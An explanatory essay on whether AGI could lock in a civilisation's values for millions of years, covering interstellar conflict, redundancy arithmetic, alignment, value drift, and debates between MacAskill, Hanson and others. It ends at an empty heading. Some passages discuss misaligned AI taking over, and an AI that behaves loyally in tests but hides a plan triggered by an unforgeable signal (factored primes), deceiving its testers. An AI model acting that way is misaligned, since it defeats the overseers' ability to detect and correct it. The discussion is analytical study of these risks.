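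Lasers are hard to aim across intergalactic distances. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast explains that an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and that the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough for the attacker to hit them despite the five-million-year gap, but a target that changes course on purpose does not.

The same tactic works at much shorter range. Over 10 light-years, the attacker's information is 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. In that time, a habitat accelerating at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move 200 million kilometres, farther than the Earth is from the Sun. Artificial minds could live in many small habitats and keep changing course, which a civilisation tied to a planet could hardly do. They would still be vulnerable if they all depended on one star for power, or if an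 attacker had the resources to fill the whole region with projectiles.

On this evidence, conquest between stars looks very difficult, but destruction may not be, especially when the target can't move. Threatening to destroy a system's resources deters an invader who wants them, but not one who attacks out of fear of the inhabitants and doesn't care about the resources. Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe because of that threat, though he acknowledges the exception for invaders with other goals. Whether fear leads to war then depends partly on whether the victims could trace the attack and whether enough of them would survive to retaliate. Storing copies in other systems would make their survival more likely.

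Software minds also face a danger from hostile messages, which armour can't stop. Ćirković points out that a movement eager to spread its beliefs would need fewer resources to transmit them, perhaps as self-reproducing software, than to send an army. He expects defences against such messages to improve greatly, as they have against computer viruses. If he is wrong, one civilisation could take over another with a signal that travels at the speed of light and doesn't have to slow down on arrival. Distance would then protect only civilisations that had stopped listening for signals.

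The worst case would be a weapon with no defence. Torres mentions the speculation that empty space is only partly stable, and that a powerful enough particle accelerator could start a collapse that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Ćirković answers that nobody knows whether space is unstable in this way. If it is, and such a machine is possible, spreading out would add to the danger. If each of the galaxy's 250 billion star systems had one chance in 10¹⁵ a year of setting off the collapse, it would more likely than not happen within about 2,800 years. A strong defensive advantage would increase the risk, because nobody could force a reckless neighbour to stop. Only a government or an agreement that covered every system could prevent the collapse. Sandberg warns that nobody could enforce coordination over such distances once colonists had left, so they would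 probably have to accept the rules beforehand.

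## Could an artificial civilisation keep its values for millions of years?

Rules that colonists accept before they leave are useful only if their descendants still follow them millions of years later. No human institution has kept its aims for even ten thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could keep its aims for far longer.

Other people had already claimed that advanced AI could hold a society steady for billions of years, but Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), admitted that his own version of the claim was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Riedel began a report on the subject at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky helped to run, and parts of it went into *AGI and Lock-in*. The argument takes AGI as given and has five links:

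1. People can record complicated values precisely by storing them in whole minds.
2. Error correction and spare copies can protect those minds from damage.
3. Engineers can build AGI staff who want what the institution wants.
4. The institution can stop its staff's goals from drifting.
5. Nothing outside the institution will bring it down.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there is real uncertainty about its long-run future before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, as would the launch of many independent waves of colonists if it made worldwide coordination permanently impossible.

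Whether a feature counts as stable depends on whose uncertainty is used. The definition here uses an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict the weather years ahead or the exact DNA of people not yet born. A feature is stable if this observer would give it a very high chance of lasting a very long time.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines lock-in differently, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Suppose AI officials could rewrite a constitution with one vote, but their makers designed them never to want to. The constitution is locked in under the other definition, because everyone can predict that the vote won't happen. Whether it is locked in under Ord's definition depends on whether these officials count as able to change it.

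The predictive definition has its own drawback, as its authors point out. It treats a dictator's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for thousands of years and is still open to persuasion, but is unlikely to hear a new argument.

An institution can also be stable against every source of change except an approved one, such as a popular vote. Such an institution could protect democracy or basic rights without settling every future decision in advance.

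### Why past states fell

Many rulers have wanted permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten banned the worship of other Egyptian gods and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. *AGI and Lock-in* sorts the causes of such failures into four groups.

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
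|---|---|---|
| Invasion or outside influence | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A single power that governs the world |
| Ageing and succession | Akhenaten's successors dropped his religion | Leaders who don't age and have backups |
| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy over equality | Technological maturity, or one overwhelmingly strong coalition |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AGI soldiers and police |

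Outsiders can influence a society without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Caplan considers leadership succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Sandberg's analysis suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they grow old, but large changes follow the deaths of those who don't.

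AGI would directly remove only the problem of succession and the kind of revolt that depends on disloyal staff. Removing the other causes of change mostly requires one power to dominate the world, which AGI might make easier but doesn't guarantee. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that advanced AI would make much better predictions, so rulers would be less likely to lose power by mistake.

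Even a dominant institution would still face some conflicts between its goals. Suppose it aims to stay in power, obey a human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these goals.

### Storing values in whole minds

Writing preserves values badly because it leaves out so much. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology they had never heard of, and they didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work it out.

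An institution could ask emulations of its founders what they would have said about a hard case. If emulation isn't available, a designed mind could study a concept for a long time, discuss difficult cases with the founders, and store a huge amount of data about the founders to help it predict their answers. The institution could then load the stored mind whenever a hard case came up.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would work for many aims, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion or doing whatever a chosen group would have wanted. It wouldn't work for every value, since some people object to fixing values at all.

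### How many copies are enough?

A stored mind is useful only if its data stays intact. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader, Trammell, asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data safe for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. A petabyte is ten times the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for a brain.

Finnveden based his answer on a published error rate for computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. In his scheme, the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

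- With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.
- With three copies, the whole petabyte would still pick up a million or two errors.
- With five, the chance that the whole petabyte stays intact is 99.99%.

With seven copies, by the same arithmetic, the chance of even one error in a trillion years would be about one in 200 billion. But somebody has to keep replacing the hardware, because if an entire disk loses its magnetism, every copy on it is lost.

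To guard against that, the institution can keep the data at several sites. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction in any year, and the institution restores every lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is:

(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

Over 10¹² years, the total chance is about 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a billion billion. Adding an eleventh site would make it a thousand times smaller.

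This tiny figure depends on the sites failing independently. A faulty software update could reach all ten at once, or the people or machines in charge could delete everything. If the chance of such a shared failure were one in a million each year, the data would have about an even chance of lasting 700,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a billion, however many sites there were.

| Yearly chance of losing every copy at once | Chance of lasting a million years | A billion years | A trillion years |
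|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | almost none | almost none |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 37% | almost none |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | almost certain | 99.999% | 99% |

Finnveden and his co-authors accept this limit and claim only that redundancy protects an institution from everything except worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action. The rest of their argument has to address those exceptions. Using different hardware and software at each site would also make a shared failure less likely. With stored minds, however, too much variety could make the copies disagree about what the institution's values are.

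### Computing without mistakes

The minds also have to run without errors building up over many steps. The simplest method is to have several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. If r machines do each step, the chance that the vote goes wrong is roughly e^(−cr), where c depends on how reliable the machines are. For a computation with w steps, the chance of any mistake is then at most:

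w × e^(−cr)

To keep this below a small value δ, the institution needs r = ln(w/δ)/c machines. The total work is w times r, so it grows in proportion to w log w. *AGI and Lock-in* credits this result to von Neumann and the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger.

The number of machines needed for each step rises very slowly as the number of steps grows. If an institution accepts a 1% chance of a mistake, going from 10²⁰ steps to 10⁴⁰ only about doubles the number of machines per step. Like the storage scheme, this method works only if the machines make their mistakes independently. It also requires digital information, which shouldn't be much of a restriction because a digital computer can imitate an analogue one to any desired precision.

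Finnveden's scheme stores five copies of each bit at each of five sites, so 96% of the storage is used for spare copies. Trammell wondered whether this much copying would put a careful civilisation at a disadvantage. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need so much protection. He added that stability might even help a civilisation compete. Cancer occurs when cells stop functioning as part of the body, and it rarely helps the animal. An institution full of random errors might likewise split into factions that a united rival could easily conquer.

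### Can anyone build loyal staff?

The third link is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, known as the alignment problem. As of late 2026 it remains unsolved, and developers can't guarantee that their most capable systems will stay within the limits they set.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require only that the institution's AGI systems be about as good at pursuing the goal as a very competent, highly motivated human, and that they never deliberately work against it. The institution's spare copies should make up for honest mistakes, with a few exceptions such as a physics experiment that accidentally destroys space itself.

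They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do:

- Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a mind far cleverer than its makers.
- The institution could ban unaligned AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive.
- The staff's values would only have to be close to the founders' values. A founder might prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations.

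Human emulations would already have human values, but that would not guarantee that they kept them. Copies of one person could still come into conflict, and unless someone modified them, they would keep the human tendency to change their minds with age and circumstances.

Another hope is that AGI could inspect other AGI. In a footnote with admittedly made-up numbers, the paper supposes that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 of a network's weights in 50 days. At that rate, the cost of analysing an entire AGI would be within a couple of orders of magnitude of the cost of training it. Inspection therefore looks affordable for a rich institution, though an inspector who understood every part of a mind separately might still not be able to predict what the whole mind will do.

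In the forum discussion, Michael Plant noticed a tension between worrying that people will fix AI's values in place and worrying that nobody will be able to align AI at all. Finnveden answered that even pessimists tend to think alignment is possible in principle. He quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky worries that they will have to get it right without the textbook, on the first critical try.

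This answers the objection, because the argument is about what is feasible with enough time. But the third link could therefore hold in principle and still fail in practice, if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it. Finnveden and his co-authors think misaligned AI systems would then probably rule the world. They leave open whether such systems could build stable institutions. The systems could use the same methods of storage and testing, but they would have to align their own successors.

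### Why loyal minds might drift

Human values change for many reasons, including hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could leave some of these out of an artificial mind, but they couldn't easily leave out learning, because a mind that learns nothing soon becomes useless in a changing world.

Error correction doesn't prevent experience from changing a mind's values, because it only ensures that a computer runs its program correctly. A mind could process a new experience without error and still end up wanting something different.

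Whether an artificial mind keeps its values depends a lot on how it stores its goals. If they sit in a separate file that learning never touches, the institution only has to protect that file, and the problem of drift mostly disappears. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so learning something new can alter them. If AGI is built along similar lines, nobody can be confident that its goals would survive a million years of experience.

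Goals can also lose their meaning when the concepts behind them change. An AI might have the goal of preserving democracy, with one vote for each person. If people became able to copy themselves, a candidate could make a million copies of herself the night before an election. The AI would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and its original instructions may not settle the question. Either answer could be a reasonable reading of the old goal or a departure from it.

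So the institution needs some way to tell drift from ordinary learning. The paper suggests three warning signs:

- The mind now wants something that plainly contradicts its original values, as any sensible listener would recognise.
- An earlier version of the mind hears a fair summary of the new view and is sure that it breaks a rule it never wanted anyone to break.
- The mind's verdict depends on something it considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

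The second sign can easily mislead. Someone who had never heard of transplants would be horrified to learn that surgeons remove kidneys from healthy people. The institution would therefore need strict rules for what counts as a fair summary, or a very high bar for overruling the better-informed mind.

### Remedies for drift, and what they cost

For a difficult decision, the institution could start an unchanged copy of the original mind that holds its values, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also reset ordinary workers to a tested state after each job.

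Resetting throws away experience, so it suits short tasks better than long ones. The briefings would also get longer as the world changed. After a million years, the original might have to learn a great deal before it understood the question, and the institution was trying to avoid that learning. Whoever wrote the briefing could also influence the answer. If these minds have experiences that matter morally, constantly resetting them could be terrible, as the paper acknowledges.

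**Polling many copies.** The institution could brief each copy differently, let them discuss the case and take a vote. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, a majority of eleven would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Polling multiplies the computation needed for each decision by the number of copies, so it best suits important decisions. Voting works better for approving plans than for inventing them, because copies with endless options may never agree on one.

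The error rate falls this fast only if the copies go wrong independently. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example of copies all making the same mistake. A civilisation has fixed its values on producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new kind of matter would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's minds share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing. They all check the argument and accept it, and the civilisation fills its territory with something its founders never wanted.

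Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different minds review it. He guessed that a competent, open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably get such questions right in the end. That hope is reasonable, but the paper gives no method that would reliably expose a flaw shared by every reviewer.

An artificial civilisation could retest its workers in simulations, concentrating on crises in which betrayal would do the most damage. It could also require supervisors with less exposure to a worker's subject to approve each of that worker's decisions. For example, researchers might spend years on a problem while fresher copies checked every design they produced.

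Thorough testing takes a lot of resources and limits how quickly the institution can improve its AI, because testers may not be able to detect deception by a mind much cleverer than they are. And if an argument has corrupted a worker, it might also corrupt the testers who examine that worker. The institution would then depend on at least a few of them noticing and raising the alarm, so that it could reset everyone involved.

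Testers can't simulate every situation either. Some numbers are the product of two primes so large that nobody may ever work out what they are, but anyone given the primes can check them with a single multiplication. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the primes. Testers couldn't produce that signal, so they would never see what it triggered. They would have to find the plan by reading the AI's internal workings, or supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

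**Refusing risky inquiry.** If certain arguments kept causing trouble, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise them and keep them away from everyone else. It could go further and ban philosophy, and could even halt technological and social change. Even incoherent values might survive if nobody ever examined them.

This may be the most reliable remedy, but it also sacrifices the most. A civilisation that stopped all progress before it could leave Earth would die there, probably within a billion years or two. One that banned only philosophy might not be able to separate it from engineering. Dai pointed out that developing technology often means answering philosophical questions, such as how to use an invention safely. When Dai asked how such a ban would work, Finnveden said that most AI systems could stick narrowly to their jobs, a few could work on engineering and none would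 do anything resembling ethics, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea.

Dai's broader complaint was that the losses from keeping a civilisation's values fixed matter more than whether it can be done, for instance if the only method would lose 99% of what the future could have been worth. He then wondered if this was unfair, since he already found feasibility fairly obvious and other readers might not. His point still matters for forecasting, because few groups would choose a method that ruined most of what they cared about, though rulers who care only about staying in power might.

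### Who interprets the rules?

The institution also has to decide where its values are kept. Every AI could carry its own full understanding of them, or most could try to do what a central panel of judges would want. Finnveden and his co-authors lean towards the panel for complicated values, because the institution could put great effort into a single interpretation and any AI that was unsure could ask the panel. If every AI interpreted the values independently, small differences might grow into conflicts. Having several panels that settled their differences before ruling would avoid a single point of failure.

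A civilisation spread across many star systems or galaxies would find it much harder to keep one set of values than a civilisation on one planet would. A colony 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply, so it would need its own judges. Those judges would hear different cases and learn different things, and the centre could correct them only after a long delay. Beyond a certain distance, the expansion of the universe would make it impossible for the centre to correct them at all.

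### Protection from disruption

The fifth link deals with threats from outside. Natural disasters seem manageable. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, they threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block out the Sun for a few years. Machines with another source of energy could keep running, and copies in other places would survive any local disaster. The expansion of the Sun is a bigger problem, but an institution would have a very long time to move into space.

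Intelligent opponents are more dangerous because they can attack every copy at once. The paper therefore assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build many more loyal AGI systems than its opponents had, and use some of them to watch everyone else. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling parts of space that it didn't govern. If its staff were vulnerable to certain ideas, it would also have to stop those ideas from spreading.

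An institution could do all this while leaving most of daily life alone, but it would still be watching everyone permanently, which may be the scheme's biggest drawback for people outside the ruling group. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the institution is dominant. Without that dominance, the competition between independent powers described earlier could force it to change its values or fall behind its rivals.

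### How confident are the paper's authors?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and outside disruption are solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether if it had to.

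Staying stable for a trillion years is harder, since it requires space travel and far more knowledge of physics. They estimate that such stability is more likely than not to be possible, with 20% as a cautious minimum. This estimate leaves out contact with aliens, which Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects in roughly a billion years. It also leaves out whether people would want to build such an institution, agree on its goals and solve alignment in time. The chance that a trillion-year society will ever exist could therefore be much lower.

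The 20% is a judgement, not a calculation from the separate links. Someone who gave each of the five links about a 72% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would arrive at roughly the same number, so the cautious figure is compatible with quite serious doubts about every link.

Nobody could confirm the claim by experience for a very long time. An institution with a constant yearly risk of failure would need that risk to be below about 7 in 10 trillion to have a 50% chance of lasting a trillion years. A million years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about 3 in a million.

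However, the risk doesn't have to start so low. An institution could begin by making itself safe for a few decades, use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in the first year and halves the yearly risk every century. It has about an 82% chance of never failing, whereas at a constant risk it would almost certainly fail eventually. But it can halve only the risks it knows about, and its own tests might never reveal a flaw that all its minds share.

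## Will the long-run outcome be settled early, or would values converge anyway?

Nobody has to build a civilisation that keeps its values forever, even if it turns out to be possible. But a simple argument suggests that, given enough time, some permanent state will arrive anyway. Extinction is the obvious example, and an unshakeable world government would be another. If the chance of entering a state that nobody can leave is p each year, the chance of having entered one within n years is:

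1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000 per year, the cumulative probability is about 63% after 10,000 years and over 99.99% after 100,000. A smaller p only delays the result. At one in a billion, reaching 63% takes a billion years, which is a thousandth of a trillion years.

The long-run outcome could still be settled early, even though history so far has never settled down. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares civilisation to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves wildly while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

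The argument does fail if the yearly chance keeps falling. If p starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, the total chance over all future time is only about 2%. It also fails if the states aren't really permanent. Suppose civilisation leaves such a state at a rate of q per year and returns to an open future. Over the long run, the share of time it spends in the state is:

p / (p + q)

The table keeps p at 1 in 10,000 and varies how long the state lasts on average, which is 1/q.

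| Average time before leaving | Long-run share of time in the state |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 50% |
| 1 million years | 99% |
| Forever | 100% |

Every human institution so far belongs in the upper rows. Reaching the lower rows would require something new, such as the stable institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI would make feasible.

A regime that civilisation rarely enters can still take up most of the long run if it lasts long enough. Suppose civilisation enters one kind of regime about once in a thousand years of open history, and that kind lasts 10,000 years. It enters another kind only once in a million years, but that kind lasts a billion. In the long run, civilisation spends about 99% of its time in the second kind. The calculation doesn't show what values such a regime would have, or whether it would come early. To predict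 that it would come early, forecasters need reasons to think that the chance of entering it is about to rise.

### Why the outcome might be settled soon

MacAskill thinks the long-run outcome will be settled early. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. In the Crooked Timber post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser called several parts of this view contentious, including the claims that society is malleable now and that history tends to move from early malleability to later rigidity.

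In the later essay, MacAskill describes some mechanisms behind this picture. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably change how good the future is. He calls this persistent path-dependence, a term that also covers rulers who could change course but never want to.

In MacAskill's account, values have kept changing partly because people die and can't choose what the next generation will believe. Advanced AI could remove both limits. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers who accepted death could still design successors who shared their values. Such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, he argues, because its citizens would support it sincerely.

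Designing our successors could also fix values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and AI developers could end it by making sure each new generation agreed with them.

People might also edit themselves. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would shake, and communities might press their members to prove their loyalty in this way. Some edits would remove any motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep wanting it.

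Concentrated power would remove the outsiders who might have disrupted this. MacAskill doubts that many global dictators would reflect for a long time or give up power, though they could in principle. Dictators don't have to defend their views to anyone, and he thinks the people most likely to win such a position are unusually sadistic, narcissistic or ruthless. Even without a single dominant power, the first settlers' division of space could last if star systems were easy to defend.

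### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably keep power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure its power for the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the point of no return could come long before anyone knows how to make an institution permanent.

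Doubling covers cosmic spans surprisingly fast. Starting from 10 years, a regime needs only 37 stages to pass a trillion. What matters is how reliable each stage is:

- If every stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a 2% chance of completing all 37.
- At 99%, the chance is 69%.
- If the first stage has a 10% risk of failure and each later stage has half the risk of the one before, the chance is 81%.

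A regime that doubles its planned lifespan without becoming more reliable will probably still fall. Past regimes have often used power to gain more power, but none has come close to a steady series of doublings.

MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then preserve some of the Constitution's liberal values.

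### What does "a third of the variance" mean?

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. The variance would fall by about a third if this century's events moved a well-informed forecaster's probability of an excellent future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. It would fall by the same amount on average if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing.

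On either reading, most of the uncertainty remains after 2100. The estimate is therefore more moderate than some of MacAskill's earlier language, such as his book's remark that "we hold the entire future in our hands".

He gives reasons for this but no calculation. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI arriving at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks AGI would more likely than not bring explosive technological growth, during which even a small lead could become decisive. The leaders would have good reasons to tighten their control, if only to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and longer lives would give them more to gain from staying in power.

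His historical examples show that rulers will try to impose their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the examples are much weaker evidence that rulers can keep those values in place. Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia, another of his examples, lost power within four years.

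MacAskill attributes most of the fall in variance to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He thinks extinction would leave the future of this part of the universe less settled than people assume, even though it seems like the one state that is certain to be permanent. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he gives more than a 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50% even if nobody on Earth did. If both chances were exactly one half and independent, there would be a one-in-four chance that the region stayed empty.

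### Would clever minds agree about values?

Who takes control early would matter much less if reflection led all thoughtful minds to the same values. Many people who believe in this convergence are moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, an AI, an alien or an emulated human might discover moral truths much as they would discover truths about prime numbers.

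The usual reply to the view that values would converge is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and use all of that skill to make paperclips.

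The thesis can be true even if moral realism is, because a machine might know every moral truth and not care. Some philosophers hold that sincere moral belief always brings some motivation, but the machine might have a stronger desire for something else, or its makers might have built it to plan without forming moral beliefs at all. Bostrom's claim is only about which minds are possible, so it is compatible with both a universe full of paperclip makers and one in which nearly every mind becomes kind.

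The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bolder claim that training AI with anything like current methods would almost always produce alien preferences. They compare AI training with evolution, which shaped human taste when food was scarce, yet humans now like sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument is too broad, because it would apply to any descendants whose values change, including biological ones.

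In the discussion of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argued that the sucralose mistake was predictable, because a creature with limited brainpower will use rough detectors for useful things like sugar, and something new can fool them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection in this way.

That leaves a middle position, in which people can foresee that an AI's values will go astray but not where they will end up.

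### The case against convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, given good conditions, come to hold the right moral view and act on it. They think this is unlikely.

People today agree on the value of many things, such as health and wealth. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people may stop agreeing once they have plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals. With unlimited technology, the first might want to fill the galaxy with minds in constant bliss that hardly want anything, and the second would see little point in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and go 10 metres in any direction are still close to one another, but after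 100 miles even small differences in direction will have put them far apart.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that values would converge. The spread of liberal values might have depended on which countries industrialised first or won the major wars, or on an economy that needed educated workers. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude could do.

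Better advice from AI would correct factual mistakes, but people would still have to want the advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook. Even someone who learned what she would believe after a million years of thought might find that future self repellent and ignore its views.

Wealthy people who have everything they want for themselves can afford to be generous, but some selfish wants have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires together hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is only 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return.

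The main argument against convergence is that values may not converge whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may well strike most people as bizarre. They might accept it without being motivated to act on it, or, if moral belief does bring motivation, avoid learning something that would force them to change. If realism is false, nothing outside the minds themselves makes their values converge. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If two minds had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20.

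This argument is persuasive against exact agreement, but it assumes that a future must be very close to ideal to achieve most of its possible value, a premise MacAskill and Moorhouse defended in an earlier essay. If rough agreement is enough, shared opposition to suffering might matter more than disputes about the best kind of joy.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss another influence that might change the values of reflective minds. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection produced some human values in a way that gives no reason to trust them. An AI that accepted these arguments might drastically revise the values it had learned from people. That could remove some of the differences in values that come from accidents of history, but the AI would need some other standard to replace the values it rejected, and different AI systems might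 choose different standards.

### If humans would agree, would machines?

MacAskill and Moorhouse find either no convergence or very broad convergence more plausible than the common view that humans would agree with one another after enough thought, while AI systems and aliens would reach different conclusions. Shared human nature is too vague to settle all the detailed questions, so if humans did agree on them, something else would have to explain it, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of experience. Those would probably affect other minds too.

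This weakens the assumption that the future's values depend mainly on whether humans or machines are in charge. But it doesn't make a machine takeover safe, because nobody's values might converge.

Minds that disagree might still trade. A group that wanted a pleasant, familiar world could take the Milky Way, and a group that wanted as much happiness as possible could take the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that all want as much as possible of everything. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples to a different god have little to offer each other. A group could also threaten to create something another group hates, such as suffering, unless the other group hands over resources.

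Taking trade into account, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in his 2022 book. Agreement and trade both need time and several independent parties, so an early dictatorship could prevent either. Under a dictatorship, convergence would lead to a good outcome only if the dictator wanted to reflect on their values.

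### Hanson's objections to lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that MacAskill's 2022 book conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and stops anyone from departing from its values. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson considers the second a real possibility but thinks MacAskill's most dramatic predictions depend on the first.

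He argues that immortality doesn't make a takeover likely, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another. It doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to stop working as the systems around it change.

The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programs change mostly because their owners want them to, and an owner who wanted to preserve an AI's values could keep a copy of the original and restore it. The comparison with firms is closer, because an institution run by AI would also have to learn and adapt, although a firm can't restore its founder from a saved copy.

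Hanson concludes that the takeover story depends on "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves so quickly that it soon surpasses everyone else combined. He doubts this will happen. In a later essay, MacAskill answers part of the objection by describing how treaties, designed successors and easily defended star systems could preserve values without a single ruler. But he still assumes explosive growth throughout and expects one country or alliance to end up far ahead. Someone who shares Hanson's doubts about foom should therefore attribute much less than a third of the variance in long-run outcomes to this century.

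Hanson also questions whether all influence has to come early. In his 2025 post, he suggests there might instead be a long period in which people respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. People would then be able to influence the outcome for as long as they had something to reward the systems with.

### Could keeping options open become a trap?

MacAskill and Ord have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Proposed lengths for this "long reflection" range from centuries to a million years. If values would converge with enough thought, a long reflection would give them time to converge.

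Hanson argued against the long reflection in a 2021 Overcoming Bias post, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argued that ordinary social changes often become irreversible within a few decades because so many people adjust to them at once. Preventing that for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People who grew up under it would see an unchanging world of debate as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

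This is a good objection to a period of reflection that stops nearly all change. A narrower version that delayed only a few decisions, such as how to divide up the stars, would be much less likely to create a permanent regime. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

He sees a general risk in any authority strong enough to control competition between values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than through competition alone, and thinks many people would use it to protect the values they already have. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder also warns against fixing values too soon and recommends a society that stays open to variation.

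### The colony that gets away

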